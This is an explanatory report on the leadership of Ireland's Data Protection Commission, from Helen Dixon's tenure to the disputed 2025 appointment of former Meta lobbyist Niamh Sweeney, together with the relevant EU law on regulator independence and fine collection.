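# Leadership changes at Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the appointment of Niamh Sweeney

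## From one Commissioner to three: the official record, 2014 to 2025

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Ireland's independent regulator of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It handles complaints, opens its own inquiries, and can fine an organisation or order it to change or stop what it does with data. Much of this work is domestic, and some of it concerns the Irish state. But a rule of EU law has also made the DPC the chief privacy regulator for a large part of the technology industry in Europe.

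The rule comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Under its "one-stop shop", a company active across the EU deals with one lead supervisory authority in cross-border cases, the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. For Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Google, Microsoft, Apple, TikTok, X and others, that country is Ireland. A Spaniard who objects to Facebook's advertising can complain to the Spanish authority, but the Irish regulator leads the case. It also leads on whether these companies may train AI models on what their users post.

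Under Article 60 of the GDPR, the lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other national regulators concerned, which may object. If the lead authority will not accept their objections, the dispute goes under Article 65 to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, which settles it with a decision that binds the lead authority. Because this procedure starts from a draft, it works well for correcting decisions but does little to hurry a regulator that has not yet produced a draft. This is why arguments about the DPC have concerned its speed as much as its judgment.

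### What the 2018 Act provides

The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), consolidated by the Law Reform Commission, set up the DPC in its present form. Section 15 lets the government decide how many members the DPC has, up to three, each with the title Commissioner for Data Protection. The government appoints them, but only on the recommendation of the Public Appointments Service, the state recruiter now called publicjobs. The recruiter must first hold an open competition and be satisfied that the person has the qualifications, experience and skills the DPC needs. A term lasts four to five years, and the government may renew it once without a new competition. A Commissioner must work full time and may hold no other paid position, but Section 15 has no rule about former employers.

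When there is more than one Commissioner, the Minister for Justice chooses one as chairperson, and the Act does not require a competition. The chairperson breaks tied votes, answers for the DPC's accounts and appears before parliamentary committees, but otherwise holds the same office as the other Commissioners. The government can remove a Commissioner only for incapacity or serious misconduct, though certain convictions and company-law disqualifications end the appointment automatically.

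Section 13 allows the DPC to authorise a single Commissioner, or even a member of staff, to perform any of its functions except those on a reserved list. The list includes setting the DPC's own procedures, appointing staff and authorised officers, prescribing fees, asking the High Court to halt data processing urgently, and requiring a company to supply a report on its practices. It does not include finding that a company has broken the GDPR or imposing fines. The DPC could therefore lawfully leave a decision against Meta to one authorised Commissioner, or keep every such decision for all three. A Commissioner can decide alone only with authority from the Commission as a whole. The Act presumes that a Commissioner who acts has this authority, so anyone who disputes it must prove otherwise.

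### A small office and its critics

In its first years the DPC filled only one of its three seats. Helen Dixon, previously Ireland's Registrar of Companies, became Data Protection Commissioner in September 2014, under the older legislation, and the government gave her a second five-year term in 2019. She took over 27 staff in Portarlington, a town in the Irish midlands. At an event reported in the Law Society Gazette's *Some EU data meetings ‘politicised’* (2025), she recalled that the address had become "the butt of international jokes" and that she had been surprised at how little the state had invested. According to the Department of Justice's *Minister McEntee announces appointment of new Data Protection Commissioners*, the annual budget rose from €3.6 million in 2015 to €28.1 million for 2024, by which time the DPC had about 222 staff.

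The DPC's staff grew faster than its output of decisions. In March 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, sent the parliamentary Justice Committee a submission, *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure* (2021). It reported that the DPC had the lead role in 196 EU-wide cases and had reached a final decision in four of them by the end of 2020. The count came from Ulrich Kelber, then the German federal data protection commissioner, and critics repeated it for years. The submission also quoted the European Court of Justice as finding "persistent administrative inertia" at the DPC. This overstates the matter, because the ICCL's own footnote traces the phrase to an Advocate General, who advises the court but does not rule for it.

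The DPC reported that it had concluded 80% of the cases it received under the GDPR, while the ICCL put its rate of decision at 2%. The two figures measured different things, as the ICCL counted only lead cases that had ended in a formal decision. James Lawless, the committee's chair, later compared Ireland's four decisions with 852 in Austria and 700 in Spain, but acknowledged that part of the gap might be "a reporting difference". His speech is in the Oireachtas' *Report of the Joint Committee on Justice on GDPR* (2022), the record of a debate in the Irish parliament. Dixon had told the committee that each case took time because the GDPR works by broad principles and there was little case law to guide anyone. Lawless did not accept this, as he thought a regulator should start making decisions and let the courts catch up.

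Anne Rabbitte, the junior minister who answered him, said that in 2021 the DPC had sent its European colleagues more draft decisions about major breaches than any other authority, and that they had approved over 90% of its decisions. In late 2022 the DPC was also issuing large fines, including €405 million against Meta over Instagram. These points carry some weight, but they are a better defence against the charge of inactivity than against the charge of leniency. The most revealing case on leniency was about to finish.

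It concerned behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on what a person does online. Before the GDPR took effect, Meta had rewritten its terms to make its contract with users the legal basis for processing their data, as Simmons & Simmons explain in *A busy start to the year for the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2023). Complaints about Facebook and Instagram followed, and the DPC produced draft decisions in 2021. The lawyers Hill and Hunt (2023) report that ten other regulators objected to the drafts. The regulators disputed the legal basis for the processing, the application of the GDPR's general principles, and the corrective measures, including fines, according to SCL's *EDPB comments on DPC decisions in Facebook and Instagram cases* (2023).

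The DPC referred the dispute to the EDPB, which gave its binding decisions on 5 December 2022. The DPC's final decisions, dated 31 December, adopted the EDPB's legal assessment and fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, as the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023) records. Meta could not rely on the legal basis it had been using. The Irish Times described the fines as "dramatically higher" than those in the drafts in *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023). The DPC immediately announced that it would challenge parts of the EDPB's ruling in court. In January 2025 the EU's court ruled against the DPC in the follow-on case, which concerned Meta's handling of especially sensitive data, as Tierney (2025) recounts in *Meta’s Data Practices Under Scrutiny*.

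On a question central to Meta's business, the DPC had taken a view that ten of its peers opposed and the EDPB rejected. That is evidence about the DPC's judgment, but much weaker evidence of improper influence, since regulators can read a new law differently without being pressured. Dixon has also said that neither the government nor any other public body ever pressed her about how her office conducted investigations. She added that the pressure was often greater when the DPC was investigating the government. The case also shows the limits of what any Irish Commissioner can do for a company, because even if the DPC's draft was lenient, the case ended in fines of €390 million.

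### The case for more Commissioners

The Justice Committee had issued its recommendations long before then, on 22 July 2021. The Oireachtas' *Report on the topic of ‘GDPR’ published by Justice Committee* (2021) lists some of them, starting with an urgent demand that the DPC put enforcement ahead of guidance, followed by calls for more frequent orders and dissuasive fines. There were 17 in all, and the Minister for Justice pointed out in an answer published by the Oireachtas (2022) that many were for the DPC itself to act on. Inside Privacy's *Ireland’s Joint Committee on Justice Publishes Recommendations* gives a fuller summary, which includes the recommendations concerning the DPC's leadership. These were to appoint two new Commissioners, at least one of them a legal expert, to separate the decision-making unit from the Commissioner, and to review how to strengthen and reform the DPC.

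The ICCL had asked for two of these things in its submission. Although it later raised objections, it wanted a larger Commission before the government did. It never wanted the extra seats alone. In a February 2022 letter to the minister, *Remarks regarding independent review of the DPC*, the ICCL called an independent review "a prerequisite to the reform" and said new leaders would face an impossible situation without one.

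On 27 July 2022 the government agreed to fill all three seats. The Department of Justice's *Government approves expansion of the Data Protection Commission* attributes the decision to the growing number and complexity of investigations, which the 2018 Act had anticipated by providing for extra Commissioners. Helen McEntee, the Minister for Justice, said that the DPC had done its job "very effectively to date" and that she intended to make Dixon the chairperson. She expected selecting the other two Commissioners to take about six months. Brennan (2024), in *Taking on Data Protection Commission work that's ‘beyond one person’*, says the chief reason for having three Commissioners was the perceived slowness of the DPC's rulings, above all on big technology companies. The two accounts are compatible, but while more Commissioners would solve a workload problem, the choice of people would matter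 more than their number if the cause was the way the DPC thought about its work.

The ICCL took the second view. Its statement that day, *Two additional Data Protection Commissioners are welcome* (2022), asked for a "completely independent process" to find candidates with proven expertise as investigators and enforcers. The ICCL also wanted an independent process for choosing the chair, although in its submission the year before it had simply urged the minister to use her power to designate one. It criticised the review McEntee had announced alongside the appointments because she had asked the DPC to conduct it. Liam Herrick, the ICCL's director, called the idea of the DPC reviewing itself "totally inadequate".

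The review was still under way in April 2023, according to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2023). The resulting report, the Data Protection Commission's *Governance Models*, describes four models for running a three-person body but recommends none. The review's scope partly justifies Herrick's complaint. The review team did not examine whether the existing governance was adequate or effective. They interviewed Dixon, three of her deputies, the Department of Justice and the telecoms regulator ComReg, but no complainants or foreign regulators, and concluded from the interviews that the DPC was performing well.

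| Model | Who decides | Expected benefit | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic governance | The three Commissioners together, by two votes to one if need be | Consistent decisions, shared accountability | Slower decisions, friction after split votes |
| Dedicated streams | Each Commissioner in a separate field | Speed, individual accountability | Inconsistent decisions, competition for resources; might need new legislation |
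| Supported leadership | The chairperson, with two Commissioners in support | Little disruption, one accountable public face | Resentment among the other two; outsiders may see no change |
| Board directorate | All three on major matters, each with a directorate for the rest | Better use of expertise, less tension over the chair | Competition, uneven practice between directorates |

A Commissioner with a conflict of interest would be one of three decision-makers under the classic model, but might decide a whole class of cases under dedicated streams. The review team also warned that any change would bring a period of transition that might at first delay resolving cases.

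### Dixon's departure and the new Commissioners

Dixon left before she could chair the enlarged Commission. On 15 November 2023 she told the minister that she would step down on 19 February 2024, some months before her second term ended. The Law Society Gazette's *Helen Dixon to leave DPC role in February* (2023) reported that she was moving to ComReg as a Commissioner. The two candidates recommended through the publicjobs competition were to have joined Dixon, but they replaced her instead, which left the third seat vacant again.

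Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland took office on 20 February 2024 for five-year terms, with Hogan as chair (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Hogan is a solicitor with a doctorate in law who had been Assistant Chief State Solicitor, one of the government's senior lawyers, since 2015. He had earlier worked for Amnesty International and served as acting chief executive of the Irish Human Rights Commission. His appointment met the committee's request for a legal expert. Sunderland had joined the DPC as a Deputy Commissioner in 2016, after 14 years in the Department of Justice, and had held a leading role in its supervision of social media and internet companies since 2022. His appointment offered little reassurance to anyone who thought the old DPC too close to those companies, but it gave the new leadership someone who already knew the cases.

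Dixon has been openly sceptical of the three-Commissioner system that followed her. In June 2025 she called it "a strange model" and said that running an organisation is very hard for someone "attached to two other people" who hold the same post. She had run the DPC alone for nearly ten years and might be expected to prefer a single head, but by then she had also spent a year as a Commissioner at ComReg, and the review team had listed friction among the Commissioners as a risk in two of its four models. Her objection concerns efficiency. A body in which two colleagues can outvote or replace a third is harder to run than an office with one head, but it also depends less on any one person's loyalties.

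Dixon's own career has since raised the question about loyalties that arises when regulators leave. She left ComReg on 28 February 2025, saying she wanted to "try something new", as The Irish Times reported in *Helen Dixon to leave ComReg post after one year* (2025). In March 2026 the Dublin law firm Mason Hayes & Curran took her on as a consultant on digital regulation, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Helen Dixon joins MHC as digital consultant* (2026). The campaign group Ekō calls the firm "Meta's primary law firm in Ireland" in *Ireland’s data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*, but offers no evidence that it is the primary one.

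Legal 500's *Mason Hayes & Curran LLP*, a directory entry on the firm's data protection practice, names Meta and WhatsApp among its key clients. It lists the firm's work advising Meta on appeals over the largest fine ever issued under the GDPR, and acting for Meta and WhatsApp in appeals about contract as a legal basis for processing, the point on which the EDPB had overruled Dixon's office. The entry does not show that Meta uses the firm more than any other. In *Introducing Helen Dixon as Global Digital Regulatory Consultant*, Mason Hayes & Curran undertakes that she will not consult on any matter in which she had decision-making involvement at the DPC or ComReg. That should keep her away from the advertising cases, but it would not stop her from advising the same clients on new cases.

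The two new Commissioners had a quiet start at the DPC. Brennan, who interviewed them after their first few months, found them a little taken aback when asked what decisions they had recently made. That fits the delay the review team had predicted, though a few months is too short a time to prove much. With only two Commissioners in office, Hogan could also use the chairperson's casting vote to settle any disagreement on a matter reserved to the whole Commission. The government had promised a new competition for the remaining post "as soon as possible", and in 2024 a third Commissioner was expected by the end of the year. The seat stayed empty until October 2025, more than three years after the decision to fill it, when Niamh Sweeney was appointed. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, she had spent over six years at Meta in senior public-policy posts at Facebook and WhatsApp.

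## How Niamh Sweeney was selected, and the objections

Sweeney started as a journalist at outlets including RTÉ, the national broadcaster. She then became a special adviser at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, according to gov.ie's *Minister Jim O’Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection*. The Irish Times' *Privacy groups assail appointment of ex-tech lobbyist to Irish tech regulator* (2025) reports that she advised Eamon Gilmore, then Tánaiste (deputy prime minister). She moved to Facebook in 2015 and, by noyb's count, was its head of public policy in Ireland for three and a half years. From 2019 to 2021 she was WhatsApp's director of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

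She left Meta in 2021 to run communications in Ireland for Stripe, a payments company whose chief executive sits on Meta's board. In 2022 she became a director at Milltown Partners, a London consultancy that advises companies on regulation and public debate. She left that job in August 2025, a month before her appointment, according to O'Shea (2025) in *Complaint to EC on appointment of data protection commissioner*. The government announced the appointment on 17 September 2025 (Flanagan, *Ex-tech lobbyist named as Ireland’s new Data Protection Commissioner*), and her five-year term began on 13 October.

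Several other dates are in circulation. The most important error is in EDRi's *The EU must safeguard the independence of data protection authorities* (2025), a web page from the network European Digital Rights, which gives August 2024 as the end of her lobbying for Meta. That would leave only fourteen months between lobbying for the company and regulating it, but the real gap was about four years. The page introduces an open letter whose signatories wrote that her "latest role" had ended "last August". The error probably came from confusing that role, at the consultancy, with her job at Meta, and then choosing the wrong August. Less importantly, Smalley's *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’* dates the appointment to 25 September, which is neither the day it was announced nor the day she started.

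### The selection panel

Publicjobs ran the competition, as the 2018 Act requires. The names of the people who did the choosing came out through the news outlet Politico, whose report PYMNTS's *Big Tech Lawyer Involved in Selection of Former Facebook Lobbyist* (2025) summarises. Politico had seen a confidential letter of 14 May 2025 in which publicjobs named a panel of five:

- Shirley Kavanagh, a consultant to senior executives, in the chair
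- Doncha O'Sullivan, a deputy secretary at the Department of Justice
- Garrett Blaney, the head of ComReg
- Louise McEntee, a specialist at publicjobs
- Leo Moore, a lawyer from William Fry, a major Irish firm

Moore is a partner there and heads the technology group, whose clients have included multinational and social media companies. The firm advised Microsoft in a major American case about access to data on Irish servers. It also worked for the Irish government in the dispute over nearly €14 billion in back taxes from Apple. Another candidate for the post lodged a formal conflict-of-interest complaint about Moore's involvement. Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* also mentions the complaint, but neither outlet reports what became of it.

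The letter shows that Moore, a lawyer with technology clients, held one of the five seats. It does not show that he favoured Sweeney, that Meta was among his clients, or that the other four would have chosen differently without him, so it does not support PYMNTS's description of his role as "pivotal". But a conflict of interest does not depend on any of these, because a lawyer whose clients answer to the DPC has a professional stake in who runs it. Instead, publicjobs could have looked for a data protection specialist without such clients, for example at a university or another country's regulator.

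O'Sullivan's place on the panel raises the same difficulty as Moore's, because the DPC investigates government departments as well as companies. In May 2025, it concluded an inquiry into the Department of Social Protection's use of facial matching. A senior official of one department was therefore helping to choose a regulator of all of them. This may be ordinary in Irish public appointments, and there is no sign that O'Sullivan pressed for any candidate. Still, if the test is whether a panel member's employer or clients have an interest in the outcome, O'Sullivan met it as well as Moore.

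### Protests to Dublin and Brussels

noyb objected first, in September, before Sweeney had taken up the post. Its statement was addressed to the public at large and contained no formal demand. Max Schrems, its co-founder, said Europe now had "a US big tech lobbyist policing US big tech". noyb pointed out that Sweeney had been at Meta during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data for political campaigning, and during proceedings that ended in fines of €390 million and €1.2 billion. Meta was appealing against both, so she would be joining the management of the body that had to defend them.

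The dates support this, at least for the advertising cases, which began in 2018. She may not have had any part in Meta's defence, since she worked in public policy and noyb cited nothing that connects her with the litigation. noyb also presented the appointment as a response to American demands that European countries "publicly bow before US big tech", but it produced no evidence for this conjecture about the government's motives.

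On 14 October, the day after Sweeney took office, 41 organisations wrote to Michael McGrath, the European Commissioner whose responsibilities include justice and the rule of law. EDRi led the letter, and the ICCL and noyb signed it. They asked McGrath to do three things:

- assess whether the DPC's independence could still be guaranteed
- explain what the European Commission would do if a regulator's independence were compromised, including when it would open an infringement procedure, the route by which it can take a member state to court
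- draw up a programme for enforcing the GDPR, with EU-wide rules on transparent appointments and on moves between industry and its regulators

The third request would have applied to every member state, and it is the only one that did not turn on Sweeney herself.

A second letter followed on 22 October, addressed to the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin; the Minister for Justice, Jim O'Callaghan; and the chair of the Top-Level Appointments Committee. Its 44 signatories, some of them individuals, asked for a new and fully transparent competition and an independent review of the one that had just ended. The European Centre for Press and Media Freedom published the text as *Recent appointment of third Commissioner at the Data Protection Commission* (2025). Hogan and Sunderland only received copies, although the Irish Examiner reported that the letter was addressed to them and copied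 to the politicians.

Both groups of signatories asserted that Sweeney had "continued to advocate on behalf of these platforms" at Milltown Partners, but neither named a client. The firm's website, which O'Shea quotes, advertises work for "established and emerging technology companies", including help with regulatory debates. This makes the assertion plausible, but it is an inference from the firm's business, and no published record of Sweeney's own work there supports it. The signatories were more careful about non-disclosure agreements. The first letter warned that any such agreement would make matters worse, and the second warned that she "may" be bound by one.

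### The ICCL's complaint

The ICCL took the matter furthest, filing a formal complaint against Ireland with the European Commission on 28 October through its senior fellow Johnny Ryan. According to the Law Society Gazette's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025), the ICCL alleged breaches of the EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the GDPR's articles on the independence and appointment of regulators.

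Much of the complaint concerned Sweeney's expertise. The ICCL described her as a communications expert with two journalism degrees, whose only stated legal or technical training was a 27-hour diploma in data protection. The government's biography lists a degree in European studies from Trinity College Dublin and two degrees from Columbia University, but no legal or technical qualification. The ICCL also wrote that she had been "lobbying against a high standard of protection of personal data". That characterisation rests on the posts she held and the ICCL's view of Meta's record in those years.

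Her defenders answer that she knows how the companies work. The Irish Times reported that people inside the DPC took that view, and a former colleague argued for it in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*. *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Sweeney said in 2026 that she brought "a valuable and distinct skill set" which complemented those of the other two Commissioners. She wanted regulators to recruit more people from industry, and thought Ireland's media regulator had done so successfully.

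This argument has some merit. Hogan is a lawyer and Sunderland had years of experience supervising technology companies, so the third seat did not have to go to someone with either background. But the ICCL argued that the DPC needed knowledge of how companies' systems process data, for example to understand advertising technology or automated decisions, and knowing how a company lobbies does not provide that. The competition could also have chosen an insider who was not a lobbyist, such as an engineer or a privacy lawyer from the same companies, though the objection about loyalties would have remained.

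The ICCL made similar criticisms of the panel. In remarks quoted in The Irish Times' *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney*, it said the panel had "no technical experts whatsoever" and that the only member who could claim expertise in data protection, Moore, "may be conflicted". The panel's membership supports the claim about technical experts. The ICCL also said it knew of recognised experts who had applied "in this or previous rounds" without being shortlisted. It did not name them, and "previous rounds" includes the competition that led to the appointments of Hogan and Sunderland, so some of those rejections may not have involved this panel.

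The most serious allegations were also the most speculative. The ICCL feared that Sweeney might be compromised by non-disclosure agreements "and perhaps by stock options". It cited Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former Meta lobbyist, whose severance contract forbids her to disparage the company, and argued that Sweeney could not lead the supervision of Meta if she had signed something similar. That conclusion is reasonable if the premise is true, and stock options would give her a direct financial interest in a company the DPC regulates. But one employee's contract is weak evidence about another's, and the ICCL presented both the agreements and the options as possibilities. Its warning that the industry might read the appointment as a "signal of impunity" was also speculative.

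### What Dublin and Brussels replied

The Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied with the appointment process". Its spokesperson told the Irish Examiner that publicjobs had recommended Sweeney after an open competition (*Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). That answers a charge that ministers had picked a favourite, which the law would not have let them do, but not the charge that the competition itself was flawed. The department also had an official on the panel whose work it was endorsing. The DPC welcomed Sweeney's appointment when the government announced it but declined to comment on the complaint.

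The European Commission responded on the day the ICCL filed. Its spokesperson Guillaume Mercier said EU law required a transparent procedure and candidates with the necessary qualifications, experience and skills, particularly in data protection. But it was "not empowered to take action with respect to those appointments", according to RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*. Ryan replied that the European Commission had acted against Belgium over "exactly this kind of behaviour" and had gone to court over the independence of Poland's judges.

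Mercier and Ryan were partly talking about different powers. Mercier meant the power to choose or block a Commissioner, which belongs to the member states, while Ryan meant the power to pursue a state that breaks EU law. The next section discusses the legal question of how far that second power reaches in a case like this. A spokesperson's remarks on the day the complaint was filed were not a formal decision on it.

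Three weeks later, on 19 November, RTÉ's *European Commission seeking further information over data protection commissioner appointment* quoted a letter sent to the ICCL that day. European Commission officials wrote that they needed more information from Ireland and had "started an exchange" with the authorities. This was an "EU Pilot dialogue", an informal stage at which the European Commission works out whether there are grounds for an infringement procedure. RTÉ took the letter as an apparent reversal of Mercier's position.

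The European Commission's letter concerned a different ICCL complaint, about the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which deals with collective lawsuits on behalf of consumers. The ICCL admitted its mistake and RTÉ corrected the story in *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission*, although the correction wrongly dated the Sweeney complaint to September. There have been no public reports since 28 October that the Commission has answered the Sweeney complaint, closed it or begun an exchange with Ireland about it, so Mercier's statement remains the only known response.

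### The uncollected fines

The signatories of the letter to the Taoiseach also called the DPC's record "simply abysmal" and wrongly claimed that it had collected only 0.16% of the fines it had imposed. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reports that Meta paid a fine of €17 million in 2022. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total fines imposed by the end of 2025 at €4.04 billion, so that payment alone is 0.42% of the total.

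noyb, one of the signatories, had used a figure of 0.6% a month earlier. This matches data that The Journal (2024) reported from a freedom of information release, and the 0.16% may be no more than a misprint of it. A later release, covered by Foxe, in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines*, brings the figures up to the end of 2025. Sweeney's talk in 2026 was consistent with it, and the newest totals come from The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), published in September.

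| Source | Fines imposed | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal, to October 2024 | €3.26 billion | €19.9 million | 0.61% |
| Foxe, to the end of 2025 | €4.04 billion | €20 million | 0.50% |
| Bracy, reporting Sweeney's 2026 talk | over €4 billion | about €20 million | just under 0.5% |
| The Irish Times, September 2026 | about €4.5 billion | barely €20 million | 0.44% |

The critics' figure was therefore about a third of the true one when they wrote. The correct figure still reflects poorly on the DPC, because more than 99% of the money remains unpaid. The share paid has also been falling, as the DPC keeps imposing fines and the total paid has barely changed since 2024.

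The main reason is Irish law. A company has 28 days to appeal a fine. If it doesn't, the DPC can demand payment only after the Circuit Court confirms the decision, which the court must do unless it sees good reason not to. If the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect anything until the courts have heard the case. Sweeney said that 13 of the 15 large inquiries the DPC had completed were in litigation. The two companies that paid were Meta, in the €17 million case, and Twitter, which owed €450,000. Together those payments make up nearly nine-tenths of everything the DPC has ever collected.

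noyb sees the arrangement as a sham that "creates the impression of enforcement". The court record does not fit that description very well. When Meta asked for one of its appeals to be put on hold while a WhatsApp case went through the EU courts, the DPC opposed the delay. It lost in the High Court, appealed, and won in May 2025. A regulator content to see its fines go unpaid had no need to do that, particularly as the money goes to the exchequer and not to its own budget. The low rate of collection is a fair criticism of the Irish system of enforcement, which the government and parliament could change, but it is poor evidence that the DPC is lenient. For that the critics have better material in the €1.2 billion fine against Meta, nearly 30% of the total to the end of 2025, which the DPC imposed on the EDPB's instruction.

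Sweeney also argued that fines matter less than orders to change a product. She said the DPC had directly reduced harm by requiring Instagram and TikTok to make the accounts of under-18s private by default. But orders, like fines, can be delayed in court. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over access to European users' data from China and ordered it to bring its practices into line within six months or suspend the transfers. TikTok argued that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November the High Court suspended both orders until TikTok's appeal is heard, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers. The DPC appealed against the suspension, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to take the case.

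Google and Tinder have since challenged fines of €403 million and €11 million, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) and *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026), both from November 2026. The courts have yet to settle what kind of appeal a fined company is entitled to. The Supreme Court is to hear that question in LinkedIn's challenge to a €310 million fine from 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Ten of the 13 challenges Sweeney counted came from companies in the Meta group, her former employer.

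## The EU law on independence and the safeguards adopted

Ireland's freedom to appoint a former Meta lobbyist depends mainly on three articles of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, reproduces in *CHAPTER VI*. Article 52 requires each supervisory authority to act with "complete independence". Its members must remain free from direct or indirect external influence and may not seek or take instructions from anybody. They must avoid any action incompatible with their duties and may not hold an incompatible occupation "during their term of office".

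Article 53 of the GDPR requires a parliament, government, head of state or independent body to appoint each member of a supervisory authority through a transparent procedure. Each member must have the qualifications, experience and skills for the job, "in particular in the area of the protection of personal data". Article 54 requires each state to legislate on who is eligible, and on the actions, occupations and benefits that are incompatible with the office during and after the term.

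These articles govern what members do in office and afterwards, and none bars anyone because of a past employer. They are therefore more relevant to Helen Dixon's move to a law firm than to Sweeney's arrival from industry. But the rule on benefits could matter to Sweeney, because any stock options she still held from an old job would be a present benefit.

The skills requirement does concern a candidate's past, and the Irish Act words it more loosely than the GDPR. Under section 15, in the Law Reform Commission text, the test is whether the person has the skills "necessary to enable the Commission to effectively perform its functions". publicjobs can therefore consider which skills the three-person Commission lacks, whereas the GDPR sets a standard for each member and specifically mentions data protection. The DPC's *Who we are* describes Sweeney's experience as "cross-sectoral". Her six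 years of policy work at Facebook and WhatsApp could reasonably count as experience in data protection. Still, the ICCL's criticism of her expertise has a clearer basis in the text of the GDPR than its argument about her past employer.

### Three rulings against governments

The ICCL's complaint relies on the principle that a regulator must be "above any suspicion of partiality". The phrase comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v Germany* (2010), not from the GDPR itself. The judgment interpreted the words "complete independence" in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

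In every German state, the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data were under government scrutiny. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that oversight from within the administration was not an outside influence. The Court disagreed, because this scrutiny allowed a government to influence the authorities' decisions or even replace them with its own. A government might want access to the data, or might favour companies important to the local economy.

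The Court held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough to breach the rule. Regulators might act on what they expected the government to want, which the Court called "prior compliance". Because regulators were guardians of the right to private life, they and their decisions also had to be above suspicion.

In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice applied this reasoning to one member of a regulator. The managing member, who ran the Austrian authority's daily business, was a federal official whose superior could assess him for promotion. The authority's staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery. Austria replied that its law protected members from instructions. The Court found this protection necessary but insufficient, since the prospect of promotion could also lead to prior compliance. It added that the authority was not above suspicion because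 its managing member had links with a political body it supervised.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a state may reorganise its data protection regulator but must let the incumbent serve the full term, because the threat of early removal could make a regulator defer to the government. Hungary had forced out its data protection supervisor at the end of 2011, when it replaced his office with a new authority under someone else, although his term ran until September 2014.

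The open letter led by EDRi cited the Hungarian case to support action over Sweeney. It also cited the right to impartial treatment in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, although that article is about the EU's own institutions. The Hungarian ruling shows that the European Commission can take a state to court over a regulator's independence, but it also protects Sweeney. Article 53 of the GDPR allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions for the job. Unless she resigned or a court found her appointment invalid, Ireland could not simply end her term and hold the new competition that the second group of signatories wanted.

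### Whether the phrase covers a former employer

The change from the directive to the GDPR makes little difference, since the EDPB (2022) relied on all three rulings when it applied Article 52 to a draft Belgian law. It is less clear whether a rule the Court developed in cases against governments also covers a company that a Commissioner once worked for.

The critics can start from the principle, which Germany itself accepted, that a regulator must be independent of the companies it supervises. The Court said that independence rules out "any influence exercised by the supervised bodies" as well as influence by the state. If the mere risk of influence by a government is enough to compromise independence, it is hard to see why the risk of influence by a company should be treated more leniently. The Austrian case also depended on one member's links with a body that the regulator supervised,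 and the DPC supervises Meta.

The Court's concern about economically important companies is relevant to Ireland. Simon McGarr, a solicitor who runs a data protection consultancy, told RTÉ that there was a belief abroad that Ireland had regulated technology companies too lightly because they were so prominent in its economy. However, the Court accepted that a government may appoint a regulator's management.

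The opposing argument is that each of the three governments had power over the regulator at the time and could replace a decision, hold back a promotion or end a term. Meta cannot do any of these things to Sweeney, who left the company in 2021. If past employment were enough to compromise independence, her two colleagues' appointments would also be in doubt, because both had worked for the government and the DPC supervises the state as well as companies. The Court condemned state influence, yet the ICCL's complaint is only about Sweeney.

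The more convincing reading of the case law is that a past job alone is not enough to compromise independence, so her appointment probably did not breach Article 52. A continuing tie, such as stock options or a contract that forbade her to criticise Meta, would change this by bringing her position much closer to the Austrian official's, but the ICCL raised both only as possibilities. A lawful appointment also does not mean that she can decide every case, because Article 52 requires members to be free from influence in all their work.

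### What the European Commission can do

Guillaume Mercier, the European Commission's spokesperson, was right that the Commission cannot choose or veto a Data Protection Commissioner. But it can open an infringement procedure, which starts with a letter of formal notice to the state, followed by a reasoned opinion and then referral to the Court of Justice. The Commission can do this quickly, as it did with Hungary. It sent a formal notice on 17 January 2012, less than three weeks after Hungary's data protection supervisor left office, and referred the case to the Court in June. The judgment took almost two more years.

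Belgium is a closer precedent, because the dispute there was about who sat on the authority. DeBandt's *Belgium faces further action by EU Commission* (2021) describes a formal notice in June 2021 and a reasoned opinion in November, both based on the GDPR's requirement of independence. The European Commission objected that some members reported to a committee dependent on the government, had taken part in government projects on COVID-19 contact tracing, or belonged to the state's Information Security Committee. According to The Brussels Times' *Commission to start legal action against Belgium for GDPR infringements*, one of the complaints behind the case concerned the appointment of four external members who also held public office. Two of the officers concerned had resigned by June (IAPP, 2021).

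Mercier's statement was therefore too broad if he meant that the European Commission could do nothing. But Johnny Ryan of the ICCL also went too far when he equated the Irish case with the Belgian one. The Belgian members had public roles alongside their work as regulators, while Sweeney had left her industry jobs before she took office. Removing people to solve a problem of independence can also create a new one. Belgium later faced another procedure over its dismissal of two senior officials without court review, as Belga News Agency's *European Commission launches three new infringement proceedings against Belgium* reports.

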